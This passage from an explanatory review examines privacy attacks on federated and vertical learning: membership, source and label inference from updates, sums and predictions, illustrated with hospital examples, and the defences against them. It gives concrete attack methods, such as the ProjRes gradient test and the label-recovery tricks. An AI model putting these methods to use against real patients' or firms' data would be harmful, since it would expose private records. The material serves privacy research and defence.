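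Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) noted in *FedMIA* that earlier attacks mostly used only the target participant's updates. Their attack also uses the other participants' updates. If a record belongs only to Hospital A, the other hospitals' models show how a model behaves without that record. These models serve the same purpose as LiRA's "out" models, but the server doesn't have to train them separately.

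Suppose ten hospitals take part. In one round, the loss on a patient's record is 0.6 under Hospital A's model and averages 1.2 under the other nine hospitals' models, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Hospital A's loss is therefore three standard deviations below the average. If Hospital A had not trained on the record and the losses followed a bell curve, a loss that low would occur only about 0.1% of the time. The server repeats the comparison over many rounds and combines the results. With only two hospitals, it would have just one other model for comparison and could not estimate the standard deviation.

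In *United We Defend*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of FedMIA and five other attacks that follow records over time. Ten participants trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 for 100 rounds, and the attacks used a snapshot from every tenth round. The researchers then repeated the attacks with their own defence, CoFedMID, protecting five of the ten participants. The table lists the AUC and, after the slash, the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

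| Attack | What it follows | No defence | CoFedMID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-Series | Average loss | 0.65 / 10.5% | 0.50 / 3.3% |
| Avg-Cosine | Similarity between the record's gradient and the update | 0.78 / 6.4% | 0.50 / 2.5% |
| FedMIA-I | Loss, compared with other participants' models | 0.72 / 4.9% | 0.54 / 0.2% |
| FedMIA-II | Gradient similarity, compared in the same way | 0.82 / 12.4% | 0.51 / 0.5% |
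| FTA-C | How fast the model's confidence changes | 0.71 / 2.2% | 0.52 / 4.2% |
| FTA-L | How fast the loss changes | 0.80 / 2.2% | 0.56 / 0.1% |
| SeqMIA | Several measures, read by a neural network | 0.89 / 10.6% | 0.59 / 0.7% |

Without a defence, the second version of FedMIA identified about 618 of the 5,000 members (12.4%) and wrongly flagged ten of the 10,000 non-members. That would be a serious leak in a medical data set. LiRA found 27.6% of members on CIFAR-100, but it attacked a different model and used 256 shadow models, while FedMIA needs none.

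CoFedMID relies on a group of participants who trust one another. In each round, each of them trains on only some of the classes, and together they cover all the classes. They bring back some of the records they left out if these would improve the model, and they discourage the model from becoming too confident about them. Finally, they add noise that cancels out in the average. In the two-hospital example, Hospital A could add 0.02 to its parameter and Hospital B could subtract 0.06. The server would receive 0.60 and 0.40 instead of 0.58 and 0.46, but the average would still be

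0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.55.

The defence made six of the seven attacks less successful at the low false-positive rate, but FTA-C found slightly more members than it did without the defence. The model's accuracy was 46% without a defence, and it fell by three percentage points with five defended participants and by one point with two. Training took about 1.4 times as long. The first part of the defence may not suit the hospitals well, because their model has only two labels and a hospital would sometimes train only on patients who had the side effect. Used alone, that part lowered accuracy by four points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and by seven points on CIFAR-10, which has ten. Bai, Liu and colleagues leave to future work attacks in which participants send harmful updates.

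### Language models and a single update

When participants fine-tune a language model together, they usually freeze most of it and train only small added parts. Fine-tuning also takes few passes over the data, so an attacker has little time to follow a record's loss. In *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven earlier attacks on a federated model with 14 billion parameters and got AUCs between 0.43 and 0.66. Their own attack, ProjRes, used one update from one participant and reached an AUC of 1.00 on two of the four text collections and at least 0.87 on the others.

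ProjRes doesn't depend on the model having memorised anything. It uses the arithmetic of an ordinary network layer, which multiplies its inputs by a table of parameters. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the lists of numbers that enter the layer for each piece of text in a batch, and δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the errors that training sends back, the gradient for the table is

δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + …

Each row of this gradient is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. A server that has the model can run a candidate text through it, compute the layer's inputs for that text, and check whether they are weighted sums of the update's rows.

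In a batch with one text, the text's numbers might be (1, 2, 2) and the errors 0.5 and −1. Each row of the gradient is the text's numbers multiplied by one of the errors, so the rows are (0.5, 1, 1) and (−1, −2, −2). A candidate with the numbers (1, 2, 2) is an exact multiple of these rows, so its remainder is zero. For a candidate with the numbers (2, 1, 2), the closest multiple is about (0.89, 1.78, 1.78), and the differences of 1.11, 0.78 and 0.22 add up to a remainder of about 2.1. ProjRes calls a candidate a member if its remainder is below a small threshold.

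This works only while the batch leaves some directions uncovered. In the example, three texts that were different enough would cover all three dimensions, and every candidate would fit. Large language models use thousands of numbers for each token, so a small batch covers only a small part of the space. Deng and colleagues normally used batches of 16 texts. With the 14-billion-parameter model and one common kind of added part, the AUC stayed at 1.00 for batches of up to 64 sentences and fell to 0.64 for batches of 1,024. When they trained a larger layer instead, the AUC was still 0.96 for batches of 1,024. Long film reviews, which contain many more tokens, were harder to attack than short sentences.

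At a suitable threshold, the attack on a smaller model made no mistakes on one collection of short sentences and found 84% of members with no false positives on a collection of short Yelp texts. But each test had only 100 non-members, too few to measure a false-positive rate as low as 0.1%.

The experiments also favoured ProjRes in two ways. A "member" was a text in the batch that the participant had just used, so an attacker interested in the whole training set would have to check every round. And participants sent each update after one batch, whereas a hospital that ran many batches first would mix far more texts into each update. Only exact matches count as successes, so a server with an earlier draft of a patient's note would need a different test.

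Noise can hide the pattern. In Deng and colleagues' measurements, the ProjRes attack had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.58, close to guessing, when the noise level was 0.1 or more, although their abstract describes it as effective even against strong differential privacy. The defence was still useless, because the model's accuracy fell from about 91% to between 51% and 56%.

*FISGuard* (Jiang and Shen, 2026) removes the pattern without adding noise. Before training starts, the server uses public text to choose a fixed table that reduces each layer's inputs to fewer numbers. Participants train only the table after it. In the example, a fixed table that kept only the first number would turn (1, 2, 2) into 1 and (2, 1, 2) into 2. Any number is a multiple of 1, so both candidates would fit. In most of the 12 tests, the AUC of ProjRes fell close to 0.5, and accuracy stayed close to that of the undefended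 model. But Jiang and Shen tested only the original ProjRes, and an attacker who knew about the defence could look for other signals in the remaining gradients.

Fixing one table also doesn't hide what the finished model has memorised. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) attacked finished language models that had been fine-tuned with small added tables and reached an AUC of 0.775 under conservative training settings. The ProjRes tests used different models and data, so the two results can't be compared exactly. Still, the AUC of 1.00 that ProjRes reached from one small batch suggests that the updates can be a much greater risk than the finished model.

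### Averaging, similar records and early rounds

The strongest evidence that federated training can protect members comes from participants who see only the average. If 100 hospitals the size of Hospital A trained together, each patient would contribute one part in 30,000 to the joint update. Nasr and colleagues measured how quickly this dilution weakens a participant who only watches. On CIFAR-100 with AlexNet, the attack was right 89.0% of the time with two participants, 78.1% with three, 76.7% with four and 67.2% with five. (Their main results put the figure for four at 73.1%.)

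Melis and colleagues saw a similar decline when they looked for a property of the training data, such as whether the people in a batch of photographs wore sunglasses. The AUC was still about 0.8 with a dozen participants, but fell with more. When they tried to recognise who wrote a review, the attack still worked well for some authors with 30 participants, probably because those authors used unusual combinations of words. A patient with a very unusual history may be just as hard to conceal, even with many participants.

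Adding more hospitals doesn't protect Hospital A against a server that receives each update separately, because Hospital A's update is still an average over its own 300 patients. In Deng and colleagues' tests, ProjRes worked equally well with five participants and with 200. More participants may even help the FedMIA attack, since they provide more models for comparison. Protocols that show the server only the sum of the updates are meant to remove the advantage it gets from seeing each one.

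How much averaging participants' models protects their data depends on the attack. Bai, Liu and colleagues ran some of their attacks on a model averaged over a group of participants, with no other defence. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, FedMIA-II found 1.5% of members, down from 12.4% in the separate models, and SeqMIA found none. Loss-Series, which averages a record's loss over time, found 13.3%, slightly more than in the separate models.

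Early rounds also reveal less, at least to attacks that rely on memorisation. A model first learns patterns that most records share and only later fits the unusual ones. Nasr and colleagues' server was right 57.4% of the time when it watched passes 5 to 25, and 85.1% of the time when it watched passes 100 to 300. Hospitals could therefore reduce the risk by stopping training early, if the model was already good enough. Stopping early would not help against ProjRes, which reads the batch directly from the gradient and so had an AUC of 1.00 after both the first pass and the 400th.

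The attacker can also mistake other participants' records for the target's, because the joint model trains on everyone's records and all of them tend to have low losses. Bai, Liu and colleagues found that other participants' records followed paths much closer to those of the target's members than records from outside the system did, especially when the participants had similar data. This makes it harder to tell whether a patient was in Hospital A's training set in particular. In the running example, that does little to protect the patient, because everyone in either hospital's training set has the disease.

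### Finding out whose record it was

Some attackers want to know which participant supplied a record. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, calls this source inference and describes research in which a server did it effectively without disturbing the training. In a simple version, the server can run the record through the model each hospital uploaded and see which gives the lowest loss. If the loss on a patient's record is 0.2 under Hospital A's model and 0.7 under Hospital B's, Hospital A is the more likely source.

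Knowing which participant a record came from can reveal more than knowing that it was used in training. Suppose a cancer centre, a psychiatric clinic and a general hospital jointly train a model to predict how long patients will stay. Someone's membership in the joint training set reveals only that one of the three treated them, whereas tracing their record to the psychiatric clinic reveals that they were treated there, which is much more private.

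Several results for attacks on updates partly measure source inference. In Bai, Liu and colleagues' tests, 9,000 of the 10,000 non-members came from other participants' training sets, so the attacks mainly had to tell the target's records from other participants' records. On CIFAR-100, five of the seven attacks became more successful as the participants' mixtures of classes grew more uneven, while the AUCs of the two FTA attacks fell from 0.74 to 0.49 and from 0.80 to 0.61. In the most uneven case, FedMIA-II found 76.0% of the target's members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 12.6% when the mixtures were equal. With CoFedMID protecting two participants, it found 0.2%.

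Part of FedMIA-II's increase may come from recognising the kind of record each participant holds. If one participant holds nearly all the pictures of sharks, an attacker can guess the source of a shark picture without detecting any trace of that picture. Similarly, if one hospital treats most of a region's patients with a condition, an attacker could more easily trace those patients to it. But the 76.0% doesn't show how much more easily the attacker could tell them from patients with the same condition who were in nobody's training set.

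Participants find it harder to tell whose record was used, because they see only the joint model. If there are only two hospitals, Hospital B knows that any training record that isn't its own must be Hospital A's. With more, a participant needs outside information, which the timing of the training can supply. Melis and colleagues had a new participant join after 250 rounds with photographs of a particular person. The attacker's score for that person's presence was around 0 until then and rose almost to 1 right afterwards. An attacker who knew who had just joined would also have known which participant supplied the photographs.

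## Whether sharing only sums or predictions hides membership

Many of the attacks on updates work only if the attacker can see one participant's update by itself. Designers of joint training systems can therefore argue that the hospitals can prevent the leak by sending less. The hospitals could show the server only the sum of their updates, or they could keep their parameters to themselves and exchange only predictions about public records.

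### Adding updates under masks

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the participants' updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* defines the protocol's aim as revealing nothing about anyone's private value "except what is learnable from the aggregate value itself".

In the standard method, which TU Berlin's *The Bonawitz Pairwise-Masking Protocol* explains, every pair of participants agrees on a secret number called a mask. One of the two adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose Hospitals A, B and C have updates of 5, 3 and 8. A and B share a mask of 4, A and C share 7, and B and C share 2. They send:

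- Hospital A: 5 + 4 + 7 = 16
- Hospital B: 3 − 4 + 2 = 1
- Hospital C: 8 − 7 − 2 = −1

The server adds the three messages and gets 16, which is also the sum of 5, 3 and 8, because each mask cancels out. (Hospital A's own message is 16 only by coincidence.)

The server cannot work out the separate updates. Updates of 6, 2 and 8 with masks of 3, 7 and 2 would produce the same three messages, and so could any other updates that add up to 16. In practice, participants draw their masks at random from a huge range and let the totals wrap round like the hours on a clock, so each message looks like a random number.

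If Hospital C's connection fails after the hospitals have agreed on their masks, the server gets 16 + 1 = 17 instead of 8, the correct sum for A and B, because the masks of 7 and 2 have not cancelled. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Marcedone, Kreuter and colleagues (2017) designed a protocol that handles such failures. They proved that it keeps the updates private even if any group of users drops out at any time.

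Masking does protect individual messages. *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) describes a membership attack on the messages of single participants training on CIFAR-10. Without masks, up to 70% of the records the attack labeled as members were members. With masks, the figure was about 50%, the same as guessing. But a masked message is effectively random numbers, so the attack's failure doesn't show whether the sum hides membership.

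The participants need the sum to produce the next joint model, and anyone who receives that model can attack it as before. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* compares attacks on each institution's separate contribution with attacks on the merged result, using data from 261 people with and without lupus. An attacker who saw the separate contributions reached an AUC of 0.91, and one who saw only the merged result reached 0.61. Merging helped less when institutions were larger, since the AUC from separate contributions was 0.98 with 20 donors at each institution but 0.61 with 130, no higher than for the merged result. The researchers simulated the effect of the cryptography instead of running it, and they caution that 0.61 is the leakage under one standard attack, not a worst case.

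Some current projects accept this remaining risk. *FPLIER* (2026) relies on secure aggregation and settings that seemed safe enough in tests, but acknowledges that the sum can still reveal something about a participant.

### Guessing one update from the sum

In a sum, the other participants' updates hide Hospital A's update much as random noise would. *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) tests how well this works. The attacker is a server that follows the protocol and sees the sum from a single round. It has to work out which of two particular updates one participant sent.

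Suppose the two possible updates are 5 and 3, and the total of everyone else's updates varies with a standard deviation of 10. The server subtracts the total it expects from the others and checks whether the remainder is closer to 5 or to 3. It will be wrong about 46% of the time. But a model has many parameters, and each provides another small clue. If the two updates differ by 2 on each of 400 parameters, and the others' updates vary independently on each, the distance between the two possibilities is

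Δ = (2 / 10) × √400 = 4 standard deviations

and the server will be wrong only about 2% of the time.

Real parameters do not vary independently, and Ngo and colleagues' attack allows for the way they move together. They also worked out how many participants it would take to hide an update. If there are d parameters and n other participants, and the only restriction on updates is their overall size, then the two updates that are easiest to tell apart differ by at least about

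Δ = 2 × √(d / n)

Keeping this distance down to 1 would take at least four other participants for every parameter, but most models have far more parameters than participants. Training the model in smaller pieces does not help, because the server can combine the information from all the pieces.

Ngo and colleagues tested two small models with 60, 70 or 90 participants. A 210-parameter model predicted income from census data, and a 7,850-parameter model recognised handwritten digits. The server could simulate the participants' training to learn what updates usually look like. On the census data, the server's false-positive and false-negative rates could both be as low as 0.5%, and on the digits they were lower still. Going from 60 participants to 90 gave only slightly more protection.

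Detecting an update, which Ngo and colleagues call membership inference, is much easier than detecting a record. They searched thousands of simulated updates for the census model, and a thousand for the digits, to find the pair that was easiest to tell apart. To test whether one patient was among Hospital A's 300, the server would need to work out the hospital's update both with and without that patient, which would normally require the other 299 records. Those two updates would also be much more alike. If they differed by 0.02 on each parameter instead of 2, the server in the example would need 4 million independent parameters to do as well as it did with 400. Large models have that many parameters, but those parameters are far from independent.

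The experiment also left out some advantages a real server would have. It covered only the first round, and a server that watches later rounds can collect more evidence. The results do not show that a server could pick out individual patients from a sum, but they are a good reason not to rely on other participants' updates as noise. Ngo and colleagues recommend further protection, such as deliberately adding noise.

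### When a participant leaves

Drug companies might want to train a model together that predicts which chemical compounds act on which proteins. Each company would train on records of its own compounds, and a competitor who learned that a company had used a certain compound might guess what drug that company was working on. Pejo, Remeli and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Drug Discovery*, tested this case by dividing a public database of compounds among ten simulated companies that used secure aggregation.

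Each compound was represented by a list of 32,000 numbers, with fewer than 70 of them non-zero on average. If a feature is zero for every compound in a batch, the parameters attached to it get a zero gradient, as happens with an unused word in a language model's embedding layer. The attacker looks up the candidate compound's non-zero features in the summed update. If more than half of the parameters attached to each of those features have non-zero gradients, the attacker concludes that some company used the compound in that batch. The attacker doesn't need the compound's label or any similar data.

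The first attack was right 82% of the time. It identified every compound that was in the batch, but 26% of the compounds it labeled as members were not, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 35% of absent compounds. A second attack, on the finished shared part of the model, was right 62% of the time.

These attacks reveal that somebody used the compound, but not who. A change in the group can reveal who it was. If the three hospitals' updates add up to 16, and the sum falls to 11 when Hospital A leaves, A's update was 5, provided that the other two stayed the same. In real training they would not stay the same, so Pejo and colleagues checked whether the attacker stopped detecting a compound after a company left. They had one company train with the others for 30 passes over the data and then leave, while the others continued for another 30. The attacker detected one of the departing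 company's compounds in 26 of the first 30 passes and in none of the last 30. If the departure had made no difference, such a split would happen by chance about four times in 10 trillion.

The attacker could therefore attribute the compound to the company that left, even though secure aggregation had worked as intended. But the compound in this test did belong to that company, so the result does not show how often an attacker would attribute a compound to the wrong company.

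The group also changes if only some participants take part in each round. Suppose the sum is 8 for Hospitals A and B, 13 for A and C, and 11 for B and C. If each hospital's update stays the same across rounds, A's update is (8 + 13 − 11) / 2 = 5. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) presents an attack that similarly separates the participants' contributions. The attack inferred membership more accurately when it separated only certain features of the updates than when it tried to recover each update in full.

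Pejo and colleagues recommend keeping the same participants throughout training. They also found that compounds are harder to detect when companies set small gradients to zero before sending their updates. With this defence, the attack on the sum was right only 50% of the time and the attack on the finished model 54%, while the model's accuracy rose from 71% to 73%. The researchers tested the defence only against their own two attacks, and it comes with no guarantee against others.

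### Exchanging predictions

Hospitals can also train together without sending updates. In *AIMHI*, Abourayya, Kamp and colleagues (2022) proposed a system in which each hospital trains its own model and uses it to label a public collection of unlabelled records. A server takes a majority vote on each record. If Hospitals A and B predict the side effect for a patient in the public collection and Hospital C does not, the winning label is "yes". All three hospitals then add that patient and label to their training data and repeat the process.

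The researchers tested AIMHI on CIFAR-10 with five participants. The attacker was a server that could send the participants a forged public collection and read their predictions. Its AUC was 0.51 against AIMHI and 0.96 against ordinary federated learning. The two methods produced about equally accurate models. The attacker had one attempt against AIMHI and 500 against federated learning. With 150 attempts against each, the AUCs were 0.56 and 0.94, so the number of attempts explains little of the difference.

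A later version, called FedCT, gave similar results on five image collections, including brain scans and chest X-rays. *Little is Enough* (Abourayya, Kleesiek and colleagues, 2023) reported AUCs of 0.51 to 0.53 when participants shared only labels, 0.59 to 0.63 when they shared a probability for every label, and 0.71 to 0.76 when they shared parameters.

*Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) reports much more successful attacks on three systems of the same general kind. In federated distillation, participants learn from one another's predictions. In these three systems, they send the server their model's scores or probabilities for every label. The server also chooses the public records for each round, so it can include the candidate record without breaking the rules.

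Shi and colleagues adapted LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, to this situation. One version uses the other participants' models as LiRA's "out" models, which works if the participants have similar data. The other version trains models to imitate the target participant's model, using its answers on public records. The imitations behave like the target's model on most records but are less confident about records that only the target trained on.

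With ten participants and CIFAR-10, the first version found 20% to 22% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. The second found up to 36% at the same rate, and up to 19% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It did almost as well at the 1% rate when the public pictures came from CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10.

### Why the results differ

The two groups used some of the same image collections, so their results can be compared. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing. The last two rows show results for DS-FL, one of the three systems Shi and colleagues attacked, when participants held similar mixtures of classes.

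| What participants share | Attack | AUC on CIFAR-10 | AUC on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels (FedCT) | General auditing tool | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Probabilities | General auditing tool | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Parameters | General auditing tool | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Scores (DS-FL) | LiRA with other participants' answers | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Scores (DS-FL) | LiRA with imitation models | 0.90 | 0.54 |

Part of the difference comes from what the participants send. For the unusual patient in the earlier LiRA example, a server that receives a probability of 99.6% instead of the usual 95.3% has good evidence that Hospital A used the record. If the hospitals send only labels, they all send the same one, so the label doesn't reveal whether Hospital A used the record. The first two rows support this explanation, because the same auditing tool did worse against labels than against probabilities.

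The results also depend on the attack. On CIFAR-10, LiRA did far better against scores than the auditing tool did against probabilities or even parameters. The attack may not explain the whole gap, because the experiments also used different networks and numbers of participants. Such figures can vary widely between set-ups. With five participants, the AUC against ordinary federated learning on CIFAR-10 was 0.96 in the AIMHI experiment and 0.73 in the FedCT experiment.

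LiRA nearly failed on Fashion-MNIST, apparently because the models overfit less there. Before the participants collaborated, their models were right on about 79% of new clothing pictures but only 55% of new CIFAR-10 pictures, so the clothing models had much less room to do better on their own training records. More training on private data helped the attacker. In one test, raising the number of passes per round from two to six increased the share of members found from 8% to 15%. Very uneven mixtures of classes cut the attack's best result on CIFAR-10 from 36% of members to 13%, because a model that has mostly seen one class is confident about that class whether or not it trained on a particular picture.

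A hospital could refuse to answer questions about records in its training set. Shi and colleagues tried two ways around this. The server can use the hospital's other answers to train an imitation of its model and question that instead, or it can ask about slightly altered copies of the record. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found between 4% and 5% of members either way, down from over 20% when the hospital did not refuse.

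Sharing only labels appears safer, but the evidence is weaker than an AUC of 0.51 suggests. Abourayya and colleagues warn that their measurements may misjudge the risk to the most vulnerable records. A server that can forge the public collection could also fill it with altered copies of one candidate record and count how often the hospital's label changes. Choquette-Choo and colleagues' label-only attack successfully used this kind of evidence against finished models.

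AIMHI and FedCT also leave each hospital with its own model, trained directly on its own patients' data. If Hospital A gives that model to other clinics, they can attack it like any other finished model, and any member they find must have come from Hospital A or the public collection.

### When a sum protects members

A sum hides Hospital A's update only if enough of the other participants keep theirs secret. If three hospitals' updates add up to 16, and Hospitals B and C tell the server that they sent 3 and 8, the server can subtract 11 and recover A's 5. A hospital's protection therefore depends on how many participants it can trust not to pool their information. Ngo and colleagues' results suggest that even 90 participants may be too few to hide an unusual update.

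The server also has to be honest. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a malicious server can get round secure aggregation however many participants there are, even if the protocol itself is perfect. Comparing the models they receive is again a sensible precaution for the hospitals.

The same hospitals should also take part in every round. If one has to leave, training a new model from scratch without it does not fully solve the problem, because anyone who kept the old model can compare the two. If the old model shows signs of having been trained on a patient's record and the new one does not, that patient may well have come from the hospital that left.

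Finally, the hospitals need to limit who can use the joint model. Pejo and colleagues describe a way to hide even the sum from the server: the participants add another mask that they all know but the server does not. If that mask is 20, the server computes 36 and sends it back, and each hospital subtracts 20 to get 16. But the hospitals still have the model, and so does anyone they sell it to.

If all these conditions hold except the last, someone with the finished model may still learn that a patient was in the joint training set, but not which hospital supplied the record. Hiding the hospital would help the psychiatric clinic's patients in the earlier example, but not the patients of the original two hospitals, who all have the same disease.

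## When one party holds the features and another the labels

A joint model built by a bank and a hospital comes closest to keeping data and labels with their owners. Suppose the hospital wants to predict the side effect and expects the bank's records of customers' purchases to help. The bank keeps these features, the hospital keeps the labels, and neither shares them. But they still have to agree on which people to train on, and in ordinary vertical federated learning the hospital also has to tell the bank how to improve its part of the model. Both steps can reveal private information.

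### Matching the customers

The parties usually match their records with a protocol called private set intersection. In one version, each party converts every identifier, such as a phone number, to an integer, raises it to a secret power, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. The result is the same whichever party encrypts first, so they can match people by comparing identifiers that both have encrypted.

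As a small example, let the prime be 23, the hospital's secret power 3 and the bank's 5. A shared customer has the number 4. The hospital computes 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23, and the bank raises 18 to the fifth power and gets a remainder of 3. For its own list, the bank computes 4⁵ = 1024, which leaves 12, and the hospital raises 12 to the third power and also gets 3. The two lists now both contain 3, so the parties know they share this person.

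The bank now knows which of its customers are the hospital's patients, and therefore which of them have the disease. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Vertical Federated Learning without Revealing Intersection Membership* that banks and hospitals are often not allowed to disclose such information.

### Hiding the overlap

Liu, Zhang and Wang (2020), in *Asymmetrical Vertical Federated Learning*, proposed a protocol in which only the smaller party learns the true overlap. They argue that a company whose customers include almost everyone has little to hide, while a small company's customer list is sensitive. The smaller party mixes the shared names with others from the larger party's list, and the larger party sees only the mixture. A setting λ between 0 and 1 controls its size:

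names in the mixture / names in the overlap = (larger party's customers / names in the overlap)^λ

Suppose the bank has 40,000 customers, of whom 400 are the hospital's patients. With λ = 0.5, the right-hand side is the square root of 100, or 10, so the bank sees 4,000 names, and each has a 10% chance of belonging to a patient. With λ = 1, the bank sees all 40,000 customers, and the chance is 1%.

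During training, the hospital enters values such as zero for the 3,600 extra people, so that these people don't affect the result. Encryption stops the bank from recognising these values. The model is the same as one trained on the overlap alone, but the parties must do encrypted calculations for ten times as many people and need a trusted third party to decrypt the results. The hospital also learns the names of 3,600 bank customers who are not its patients. With λ = 1, it would learn the bank's whole customer list.

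Sun and colleagues wanted to hide the overlap from both parties. Their protocol, private set union, assigns an encrypted identifier to everyone on either list, and the parties train on all of them. Each party learns how long the two lists are and how many people they share, but not who those people are. During training, the bank makes up features for anyone missing from its list, and the hospital makes up labels for anyone missing from its own.

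If the hospital has 500 patients, the combined list has 40,100 people, and only 400 of them, or 1%, have both real features and a real label. The hospital would have to make up 39,600 labels. It would set them all to "no", because Sun and colleagues reason that positive cases are rare in many real data sets. With so many made-up "no" labels, the model would underestimate everyone's risk, so Sun and colleagues shift its outputs afterwards to correct this. They report that the model remained useful on two real data sets, but a hospital whose partner is 80 times its size would be a hard case.

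*Entity Augmentation for Efficient Classification of Vertically Partitioned Data with Limited Overlap* (2024) avoids the matching step by calculating blended labels for outputs that belong to different people. It reports accuracy on par with methods that match records first. The method is mainly for parties with few customers in common, but skipping matching also leaves no list of shared people to leak.

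### Telling real records from made-up ones

*Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* dismisses membership inference because the parties already know the members, but they no longer do once they hide which people appear in both datasets. The bank can then try to work out which gradients come from real labels, and the hospital which of the bank's outputs come from real features. Success at either would reveal who those people are.

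Sun and colleagues tested and rejected two simple defences. When the hospital made up gradients directly, the bank could tell them from real ones. When the bank filled in random numbers as features, the hospital could detect them with a standard outlier test. They recommend that the bank instead copy the features of a randomly chosen real customer.

Copied features look realistic but have no connection with the patient's label. Suppose half the patients had the side effect, and 80% of those patients and 20% of the others bought a certain skin cream. If the bank's customers resemble the patients, copied features will include the cream half the time, whatever the label. For a patient who had the side effect, seeing the cream multiplies the odds that the features are real by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and not seeing it multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

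One purchase is weak evidence, and the hospital sees the bank's intermediate output instead of the purchase. But the hospital wants the bank's data because they help predict the label, and the better they predict it, the easier it is to spot a copy. Sun and colleagues prove that drawing made-up features from the real distribution makes them as close as possible to real ones, but some difference remains whenever features and labels are related.

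The made-up labels have a more obvious weakness. They are all "no", so any customer whose label is "yes" must be one of the hospital's patients. If the bank can work out that label from the hospital's feedback, it learns both that the person is a patient and that they have the disease. So hiding who is in the overlap also requires hiding the labels.

### How the gradient reveals a label

In the simplest form of vertical training, each party calculates a score for every possible label, and the hospital adds the scores and turns them into probabilities. It then sends back the gradient of the loss with respect to each score. For cross-entropy, this is the predicted probability minus 1 for the correct label and the predicted probability itself for the others. If there are three possible labels, the probabilities are (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and the second label is correct, the gradient is

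(0.2, 0.5, 0.3) − (0, 1, 0) = (0.2, −0.5, 0.3).

The only negative number marks the correct label. Training the model further does not hide the label, because probabilities of (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) would give (0.01, −0.02, 0.01), with the negative number in the same place. *LEA* says this attack can be correct up to 100% of the time.

The hospital can avoid this by running trainable layers of its own on the bank's output. The gradient then passes through those layers before it reaches the bank, so its signs no longer correspond to labels. With only two labels, though, the direction may still reveal them. If the hospital has a single layer with weights w, and the model gives "yes" a probability of p, the bank receives

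(p − y) × w

where y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". With p = 0.5 and w = (2, −1), a patient with the side effect produces (−1, 0.5) and a patient without it produces (1, −0.5). The two gradients point in opposite directions, so the bank can sort the patients into two groups. If it knows that the side effect is uncommon, it can guess which group is which.

The length of the gradient can also reveal the label. If the model gives every patient a 10% chance of the side effect, the error is 0.9 for patients who had it and 0.1 for those who did not, so the first group's gradients are nine times as long.

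More layers or more labels make the gradient harder to interpret, but not necessarily safe. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2023) describe an attack that searches for labels that would explain the gradients the attacker received. Models built from decision trees leak labels differently. Their training sorts people into groups with similar labels, and *Eliminating Label Leakage in Tree-Based Vertical Federated Learning* (Takahashi, Liu and Liu, 2023) describes an attack that infers the labels from the lists of people in each group.

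### Completing the model

The bank can also use its own part of the model to infer labels. In the model completion attack, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2022, the bank adds new final layers to its existing layers and trains them on a few people whose labels it knows. It then uses the completed model to predict everyone else's label. *VMask* (2025) calls this the most powerful label attack at the time. A dishonest bank can make the attack stronger by raising its own learning rate during joint training. Amalanshu and colleagues explain that the hospital's layers then rely more on the bank's output, so the bank can predict the labels better without the other parties' features.

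The attack in *LEA* needs no known labels:

1. The bank sorts its customers into clusters with similar features, one cluster for each possible label.
2. It lists every way of assigning the labels to the clusters.
3. For each assignment, it calculates the gradient that its part of the model would have in the first round of training.
4. It keeps the assignment whose gradient is most similar to the real one and trains its own model on those labels.

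Suppose a bank's model has one parameter, and its four customers have features 2, 2, −2 and −2. The model starts by giving each customer a 0.5 probability of "yes", and the gradient is the average of (0.5 − y) times the feature, where y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The gradient is −1 if the first two customers are "yes" and the others "no", and 1 if the labels are reversed. If the bank receives a gradient of −1, it therefore knows that the first assignment is right.

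On a data set of 569 breast tumours, the attack correctly identified 91.5% to 96.5% as benign or malignant, depending on the model and on how the researchers divided the features. About 63% of these tumours are benign, so the attack did far better than calling them all benign. An attacker with only three of the 30 features was right 91.2% of the time. On a data set of 150,000 borrowers, the attack was right 81% to 94% of the time. This is a much weaker result, because only about 7% of the borrowers in the public version of the data had serious trouble repaying, so calling everyone a good risk would be right about 93% of the time.

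*LEA* also reports a 50% to 90% improvement over earlier attacks. But it compares its attack with model completion when the attacker has no known labels, and model completion can only guess without them. The new attack works only if the customers' features form clusters that match the labels. When the hospital has trainable layers, their parameters must also start out positive, and a hospital could prevent this by starting with a mixture of positive and negative parameters.

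### Labels that do not follow the features

In *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) call the high accuracy of attacks like these "largely an illusion". They argue that the attacks succeed mainly because researchers test them on data that already fall into groups matching the labels. They tested model completion and a clustering attack on five image collections, then gave the same images new labels. For handwritten digits, one new task was to tell odd numbers from even ones. The joint model learned the new tasks about as well as the old ones, but the reported accuracy of model completion on the digits fell from 93.9% to 18.7%.

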